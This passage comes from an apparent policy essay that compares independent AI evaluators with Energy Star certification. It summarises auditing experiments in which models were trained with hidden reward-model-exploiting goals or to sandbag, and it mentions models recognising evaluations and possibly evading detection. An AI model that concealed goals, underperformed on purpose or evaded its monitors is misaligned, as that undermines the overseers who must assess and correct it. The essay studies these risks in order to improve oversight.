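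The Anthropic terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Apollo's terms come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of the promised employee-level access. Mother Jones was harsher, and its parent company is suing OpenAI. But Transluce also said in its own announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's, which supports the Mother Jones article's main point.

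Companies can also change the terms. People who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what* said that both developers wanted strict control over what evaluators published as recently as October 5, and that Anthropic's position had softened by October 8. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. EPA's conditions for certifiers, by contrast, applied to every manufacturer, and none could negotiate them.

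Energy Star certifiers report failures to EPA first, whereas Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board rather than to a public agency. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Delay is reasonable when a report describes a security flaw that attackers could use, but in the meantime regulators might not know about the flaw.

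Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

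The White House accord that the leading AI companies signed in September commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Like Energy Star, the accord is voluntary, but EPA owned the Energy Star label and could refuse it to a company that rejected outside certification. An AI developer that ignores the accord loses no label and can keep selling its models.

Legislation could provide that leverage. Illinois' SB 315 schedules outside audits to start in 2028. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, who could then have used their certificates as a defence in some civil lawsuits. That legal benefit would have made certificates valuable, as rebates and tax credits did for Energy Star, but it would also have made lenient certifiers more attractive. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a state register of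 AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct.

Courts can also force companies to disclose records. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a lawsuit comes only after something has gone wrong, and these allegations have not been proved.

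### What would a covert test of AI evaluators look like?

GAO knew that all its applications were false, so it could count how many the program caught. Researchers have run a similar test for AI by giving auditors a model with a planted flaw.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment at Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. During training, developers often use a *reward model*, an automated grader that scores a model's answers. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents that described biases in these graders, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases and to hide this aim. The model also exploited biases from the documents that the researchers had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggested that it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from the grader.

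Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how the researchers had trained it. Three found the hidden goal. They searched the training data, examined the model's internal workings and tried prompts that might expose the goal. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

Outside testers of a released model usually have the same access as the team that failed. The experiment used one model and four teams, too few to estimate a detection rate, but the difference in access between the teams that succeeded and the one that failed fits the argument for embedded evaluators. The experiment also suggests that training data, which a company might prefer to keep confidential, can be among the most useful evidence.

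Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers tried the same kind of exercise with AI agents as the auditors, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. A single agent identified the planted goal in about 13 percent of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. Automated audits are cheap enough to repeat for every version of a model, but at these rates a single agent's failure to find a hidden goal would be weak evidence that the model has none.

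The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied a flaw closer to a false efficiency claim. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions, a behavior known as *sandbagging*. A second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Reading the models' answers did not expose a sandbagging model that convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training was more effective. Even one correct example of the task was enough to bring out the sandbagging models' full ability. However, training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

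An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to decide whether its original low score was deliberate, because they can train the model on the task and use the higher score.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) provides a larger set of test cases, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. The models did not admit to the behaviour when asked. The researchers' automated auditor did best with tools that generated varied questions for the model, while some tools that had worked well on their own did not help it much. Its success also depended greatly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. A success rate from one set of planted flaws may therefore be a poor guide to how well an auditor would find flaws that arise by accident.

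In all these experiments the auditors knew they were taking part in an exercise, whereas EPA's reviewers did not know that GAO's applications were fake. A reviewer who expects a trick looks harder. The experiments are therefore more like proficiency tests, which show what a laboratory can do, than covert tests of its everyday work.

A closer equivalent to GAO's test would put a flawed model among the models that evaluators routinely examine, along with some that have no planted flaw, to catch evaluators who are too suspicious. Another version would insert harmful actions, contained so that they do no damage, into the stream that a company's monitors watch. OpenAI has stress-tested its monitors with METR and plans another assessment of them. To reproduce GAO's test, an office that answered to neither the developer nor the evaluator would have to run it, and few of the people being tested could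 know about it. The test might also include a forged document, since accepting the applicant's evidence was the mistake that let the metal roof panel through.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI safety has no agreed unit or published test method, as a refrigerator's energy use does, and even measuring programming ability produced three incompatible figures for one model. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that OpenAI told NPR there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, on the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce will use it to document its pilot. AEF-1 is closer to the accreditation rules for Energy Star laboratories than to a product specification.

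AI benchmarks also become outdated much faster than appliance specifications. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes an annual survey of AI, found that models take only months to master tests intended to stay difficult for years. If a certification scheme kept each specification for years, as Energy Star does, it could end up using a test that every new model passes.

An AI developer can update a model, add tools or change its safeguards after an evaluator has finished, whereas a refrigerator stays much the same after it leaves the factory. The same model can also perform very differently in another harness, as Astra did. EPA requires a new model number for a redesigned product. An AI equivalent would need reports that identify the exact version and its surrounding software, and a rule about which changes call for a new test.

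Models may also recognize a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and warned that fewer signs of misbehaviour in future models could mean that they had learned to evade detection. A refrigerator tuned to the test performs better there than in ordinary use because an engineer made it that way. Training could produce the same gap in an AI model without anyone at the company intending it, so an honest developer and an honest evaluator might both report a result that does not hold in ordinary use. Varying the test helps, and so does examining records of real use, which Apollo intends to do at OpenAI.

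EPA can publish the names of disqualified products without harming anyone but their makers. An evaluator who found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon could not safely publish the questions and answers that proved it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a reason for evaluators to see confidential evidence and share their conclusions with the public. The public then has to trust the evaluator, so its independence matters more than an Energy Star certifier's, because anyone with the right equipment can buy a labelled refrigerator and repeat the test.

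The most important difference is that AI developers have a reason to want low scores on some tests. Manufacturers wanted their products to look better than they were, and AI developers have the same motive on benchmarks. But a high score on a test for dangerous abilities may oblige a developer to delay a release or restrict its customers.

A low score is also easier to get. Careless testing can make a capable model look weak, because a tester can stop early, use a poor harness or write unhelpful instructions. ARC Prize's standard setup produced lower scores even though no one intended to mislead. By contrast, a manufacturer cannot make a wasteful refrigerator perform well by testing it carelessly, unless the test leaves something out.

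Energy Star's formula gives refrigerators with erratic test results the benefit of the doubt, and a mistake only raises the owner's electricity bill slightly. Applied to METR's results, the same principle would clear an AI model because its time horizon might be anywhere between 13 and 11,400 hours. METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure suits a comparison of legitimate skill, but it also gives the lowest figure. For a safety threshold, an evaluator should take the high end of the plausible range seriously, and the developer should have to show that the danger is absent.

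### Would early outside certification give false assurance?

Critics of embedded evaluation fear that an outsider's approval would make the public more confident than the evidence justifies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also thought that six people could not audit a leading AI developer. He warned that they would see only part of the company's work and that the rest would be "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

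Experience after the Hugging Face break-in supports the point about staffing. Mother Jones reported that three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers can easily miss such a warning when a company or newspaper reports only that outsiders have assessed a model.

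Energy Star's history gives this objection some weight. Every product carried the same label, so shoppers could wrongly assume that a self-certified refrigerator had been checked by an outside party. Some light bulbs that burned out too soon passed even outside testing.

Consumers had false assurance under self-certification too, when there were no outside certifiers. If AI evaluators stayed away until they had enough staff and settled methods, the public would have only the developers' own statements, and the evaluators would have less chance to improve their methods. METR called its restricted evaluation an excellent step forward for this reason. Outside review has also produced unwelcome findings, including METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report. GAO's false applications were less successful where the rules required outside verification.

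The objection is stronger against a general seal of approval than against a report on particular claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, drawing on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Readers would learn what went wrong from a negative finding, and a positive finding would not certify the model's other behaviour.

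Such a report can also list the records the evaluator requested but did not get. Transluce has promised to publish its requests, OpenAI's answers and their effect on its conclusions. Readers could then tell whether an evaluator found nothing despite a thorough search or because OpenAI had refused it the records, a distinction shoppers could never make from the Energy Star label.
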